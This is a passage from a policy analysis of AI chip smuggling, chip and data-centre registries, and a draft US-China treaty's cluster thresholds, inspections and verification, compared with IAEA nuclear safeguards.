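**Transfer reports.** A front company willing to forge end-user papers would not have reported sending the servers to China, but reports from the seller would still have shown BIS how much one little-known buyer was accumulating. The $2.5 billion bought roughly 80,000 chips, which need at least 100 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used that many servers. Comparing the company's purchases with its power supply would have exposed the mismatch without an inspection.

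The notification system that CNAS proposes would have missed the Florida chips, because it covers exports and transfers abroad and these buyers presented themselves as domestic customers. A full registry would have listed 400 A100s under a Tampa property company. A person reading that entry would find it odd, but a registrar with millions of entries would need software to find it.

Journalists subtracted the chips Megaspeed had installed from the chips it had imported. With importers' reports and a list of installed chips, regulators could have done this sooner and for every large buyer. Huang told senators that diversion probably happened at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". A chipmaker's sales records don't cover resales that far down the chain, but transfer reports would.

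A location check requires a chip to sign a message, which a replica server cannot do because it has no working chip. An inspector who asked to switch on five servers picked at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one replica even if only half were fake (1 − 0.5^5). Remote pings, which CSET prefers because they cost less, would have been less conclusive, because the front company claimed to be storing the servers, and that would have explained why their chips did not respond. BIS would have needed to set a deadline for switching the servers on, after which the company would have had difficulty explaining $2.5 billion of unused hardware.

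Pings would probably not have caught the Florida group. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips that a company exports openly, and the group had no reason to install a firmware update on its older chips.

A salesperson could have asked why a property company wanted data-centre chips, but customer checks by the seller work only if the seller is honest. In both prosecuted cases the accused include people on the selling side, so a bank, the chipmaker or BIS has to do the checking. Checks on cloud customers would not have helped in either case, because the chips themselves went to China. Such checks could show who was renting Megaspeed's remaining chips, but not where the missing ones went.

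### Do leaking limits still work?

CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the American limits. If a third of China's computing power arrived illegally, it is hard to call the limits a barrier. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smugglers supplied more than all legal sources combined. Chinese start-ups told reporters that getting the chips was straightforward. The limits may also not have made computing expensive for Chinese users. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

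Defenders of the limits can point out that smuggled chips are expensive. Epoch AI puts resale prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so a smuggler's customer gets half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. Smuggled chips also provide only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3%, roughly what the American developer xAI had by itself, and smugglers spread it among many buyers.

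When computing power doubles every six months, going from 1.2 million to 1.86 million H100-equivalents equals about four months of growth. Across Epoch AI's range, the gain is two to seven months. That seriously weakens a policy meant to cause a delay of perhaps a year or two, but much of the delay remains.

The 400,000 H200s that China reportedly approved in January 2026 have about 60% of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years, which suggests that smuggling had met only part of Chinese companies' demand.

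## Registries shared between states

A national registry has to detect chips that companies and smugglers hide from the government. Under a treaty, a government may itself hide chips, and it can forge its own customs papers and classify the building where the chips are kept. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

The hardest thing for a country to prove is that its declaration is complete, because showing inspectors every chip on its list doesn't prove that it has no others. Epoch AI estimates that China had between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, depending mostly on how many chips smugglers had delivered. A declaration of 1.5 million would have been plausible, but it could have left out as many as 1.3 million.

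### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed plan for a shared registry is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign.

The draft applies to any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or have links between servers faster than 25 gigabits per second. The memory test lowers the limit for some newer chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, for example, so the draft covers any set of ten or more.

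Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register of their locations, models, quantities, serial numbers and network links. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until that body certified its destruction, so owners couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

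An appendix to the draft gives a slower timetable than the 120 days in the treaty text. The last column follows Scher and colleagues in assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Monitoring begins by | Time for the smallest such cluster to complete a banned run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
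| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline is roughly the time the smallest cluster in its row would need for a banned run. Larger clusters in the same row could finish much sooner. One with 9,000 H100s would need about 31 hours, but inspectors might not reach it until day 10. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before the treaty takes effect, which would narrow this gap if governments did it honestly.

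To find undeclared clusters, national authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then compare them with what owners had declared. Foreign inspectors would see only samples. Scher and colleagues expect sales records to help detect even secret government projects, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

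A government could still press its own companies to alter their records, so records held in other countries are a better check. China, for example, could compare American declarations with the production records of TSMC in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea, if those companies had to disclose them.

### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues want most chips in a limited number of buildings because today's chips can't be trusted to report on themselves. Inspectors therefore need physical access, and they can't permanently monitor thousands of small server rooms. Each site would have to be within about 12 hours of an airport with international flights.

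Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with cameras and other monitoring equipment added. Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a shared site. They would still own the chips and would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Governments could also buy chips or subsidise electricity at the shared sites. They could buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repaired them for secret use. In the United States, the government can take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Scher and colleagues don't estimate the total cost.

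Small owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents anywhere, without monitoring, as long as they didn't link them into a larger cluster or rotate them between sites. The draft doesn't require a register of these chips. Governments would only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone was buying enough to cross the threshold.

Most individuals would be unaffected, but the allowance leaves open the gap found in Rahman's simulation, because two such sites could together complete a banned run. The technical body could lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents, though that would make enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

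### Inspections that either side can block

Under the draft, inspectors, cameras and meters would monitor the declared sites continuously. A country with credible evidence of a violation could request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials from another country could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

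Under the draft, the whole Executive Council must agree to every challenge inspection. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Although that rule makes inspections harder to block, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

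Scher and colleagues rely partly on intelligence to make up for this. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would keep running their own satellites, informants and analysts. Blocking an inspection would probably increase suspicion, but it would also give a cheating government time to move its chips.

### How soon the measures could work

Two surveys rate how ready these measures are. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. In 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by the state of the technology.

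| Measure | 2024 survey | 2026 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | High feasibility, under a year | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Data centre registry | High feasibility, under a year | Not rated separately |
| Physical inspection | Possible immediately, with access | Deployable now |
| Locating chips by ping | High feasibility, 2–4 years | Near-term for software versions |
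| Guard processor in a tamper-proof case | Medium feasibility, 2–5 years | Needs research and development |

Scher and Thiergart's time estimates assume that governments would act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

The two surveys disagree less about the registry than they appear to in the table, because they describe different things. Scher and Thiergart's one-year registry is a database in which owners list their chips, while Ansari's gives each chip a unique identifier and follows it from the factory to destruction. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for chip identities, and warn that ordinary serial numbers wouldn't stop a determined opponent. Governments could therefore have a list within a year, but a list that a rival had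 good reason to believe would take longer.

They disagree more about secure hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could fit a guard processor to existing chips, while the longer estimate that Ansari cites includes four years for new hardware to spread. Fitting devices to existing chips would avoid much of that wait, but inspectors would first need a basic registry showing where the chips were.

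Ansari is also more doubtful than Scher and Thiergart about limiting the connections between chips, an approach they consider promising. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative and limits on external cables as near-term, and cites warnings that new distributed training methods will make both less useful.

Ansari distinguishes between those who might tamper with chips by their resources. Existing security features can make cheating expensive for a company, but a government laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, though it couldn't easily do this to thousands of chips. A state is more dangerous if it can plant a hidden flaw at the factory, because every chip from that production run would carry it. Ansari concludes that chips only need to show evidence of tampering for a treaty to work, even if they can still be altered. Inspectors would then have to examine enough chips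 to find that evidence.

The agreement that inspections could begin now is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources are not fully independent. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the 2024 survey and the draft treaty, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of the measures in their proposal from that survey. Ansari's rating of inspections draws partly on work led by Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty.

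### The comparison with nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked countries' nuclear declarations for decades. Its basic method is much like the subtraction that tests a chip registry:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a country starts the year with 400,000 H100s at its declared sites, receives 60,000, ships out 10,000 and destroys 5,000 under supervision. Inspectors should find 445,000. If they count 444,900, 100 are missing.

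Chips are easier to count than much nuclear material, which inspectors have to weigh and sample with some error each time. But even a small gap in the count matters, because those 100 H100s, about 0.02% of the stock, could finish a banned run in under ten months at 40% of peak speed. Inspectors checking entries at random would need to examine about 13,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one of the missing chips. A treaty with a limit this low needs a nearly full count, followed by continuous monitoring.

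The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to reduce repeat counting. A seal on a container shows inspectors whether anyone has opened it since their last visit. Cameras would suit a data centre, but seals would be awkward because technicians regularly replace failed parts. An owner of 10,000 chips who replaces 2% a year would have to break a seal about four times a week.

Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear comparison encouraging but imperfect. One advantage is that few companies make chips. The sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. But chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't pick them out, and inspectors can't use radiation readings to check what an owner declares.

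Data centres also differ from nuclear facilities in number and ownership. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, whose operators expect inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of data centres draw more than a megawatt. Private companies run many of them for customers who want their work kept secret. Most contain no large AI cluster, but inspectors may have to confirm this.

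A chip registry has to handle far more arrivals and disposals each year than a plutonium registry, because chips lose most of their commercial value within several years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands. In an ordinary market, hidden chips would also matter less as they aged. The draft treaty weakens that effect because it fixes the size above which training runs are banned and restricts research into better chips. A hidden H100 that still worked in five years would be as useful for breaking the limit then as it is now.

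Sastry and colleagues also point out that nuclear proliferation has no equivalent to the release of a trained model. Someone who copies a model's weights can skip the training, but would still need fissile material to build a bomb from a copied design.

### Chips missing from other countries' records

**Chinese-made chips.** American export records don't cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. The draft would put monitors in chip, memory and assembly plants everywhere, and halt production wherever monitoring wasn't possible. That would cover future chips. To count chips made earlier, foreign inspectors would depend largely on Chinese factory records, though overseas sales of high-bandwidth memory could give them a rough upper limit on how many there are.

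This will become harder if China needs fewer foreign machines and parts. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, such as the most advanced lithography, and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the second is right, other governments are losing the ability to insist on monitoring and will increasingly need China's consent.

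**Military sites.** Armed forces may have large clusters that do no AI work and that they don't want foreigners to see. The draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at such sites. Scher and colleagues admit that this could make the treaty look unfair. It would also give a government an obvious place to cheat. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate over 100 megawatts of electricity, so a similar reactor on land could power nearly 100,000 H100s without a grid connection.

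Inspectors could partly monitor the chips in a military data centre without going inside. From 1988, a treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors stand outside certain former missile plants, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly look for chips going in or out, but they couldn't tell how many were already inside. A treaty on chips would therefore still need an initial count that the armed forces accepted. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

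A registry for domestic regulation could reasonably start with new sales, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues reject this approach for a treaty, because the danger from chips acquired beforehand depends on how many are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total. On their assumptions, 100,000 hidden H100s could complete a banned training run in under three hours.

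Smuggled chips would be especially awkward to declare. Chinese owners would have to admit to holding chips that were exported in violation of US law, and the serial numbers could lead prosecutors to the sellers. The US government would probably have to promise an amnesty. If governments also offered to buy the chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled, would cost about $21 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use.

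### Who would keep the registry

| Keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One government, such as the United States through BIS | It already has legal powers and contacts with suppliers | Rivals wouldn't believe it, and allies may resent it |
| Each government, with regular exchanges | States keep control of their secrets | False declarations are easy without inspections |
| A council of the United States and China | The states with the most advanced AI can settle disputes directly | Either can block action, and other countries have little say |
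| An international agency with wide membership | Smaller countries have more reason to accept it | Decisions may be slow, and more people see the data |
| A non-profit organisation | It is independent of governments | It can't compel anyone to open a building |

Scher and colleagues choose the American and Chinese council, supported by a technical body whose head would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The council could admit other members later. This fits where AI is currently developed, but countries such as Japan and Germany would report their chips to a body they don't govern. In return, members could buy chips and keep using them, while sellers would normally have to refuse sales to countries outside the treaty.

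Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but couldn't easily sign an agreement alongside China. It isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

Chip-importing countries may fear that the registry will give the US government control over their computing. That fear is much more reasonable if the chips can be switched off remotely, which the draft lists as a possible safeguard. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't remotely disable a reactor. A registry doesn't need a remote off switch, so leaving it out would remove one of the strongest objections. Alternatively, disabling a chip could require approval from a majority of governments.

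A shared registry of large clusters could also be used to target them. Scher and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because governments could more easily disable the chips of a country that broke the treaty. A military planner would see it as a vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with missile sites in their 1991 arms treaty, and exchanged the coordinates under a classified agreement. A similar agreement could keep a cluster registry from outsiders, but a rival government that received the registry could still use it for targeting.

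Critics also worry that governments would use chip tracking and monitoring to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the most powerful AI, which would be worse. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument assumes that such AI is close and that a treaty could stop it. Someone who doubts either assumption has much less reason to accept the monitoring or the loss of the American lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues concede.

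The draft proposes that governments start with limited declarations of AI hardware, followed by annual confidential exchanges between the United States and China on where their most important AI systems run and how much capacity those data centres have. If the exchanges covered only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, nobody would have to move or sell any chips, and each side could check much of the other's list by satellite. Sastry and colleagues suggest testing such methods in pilot projects first, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they showed that seismic instruments could detect nuclear tests.
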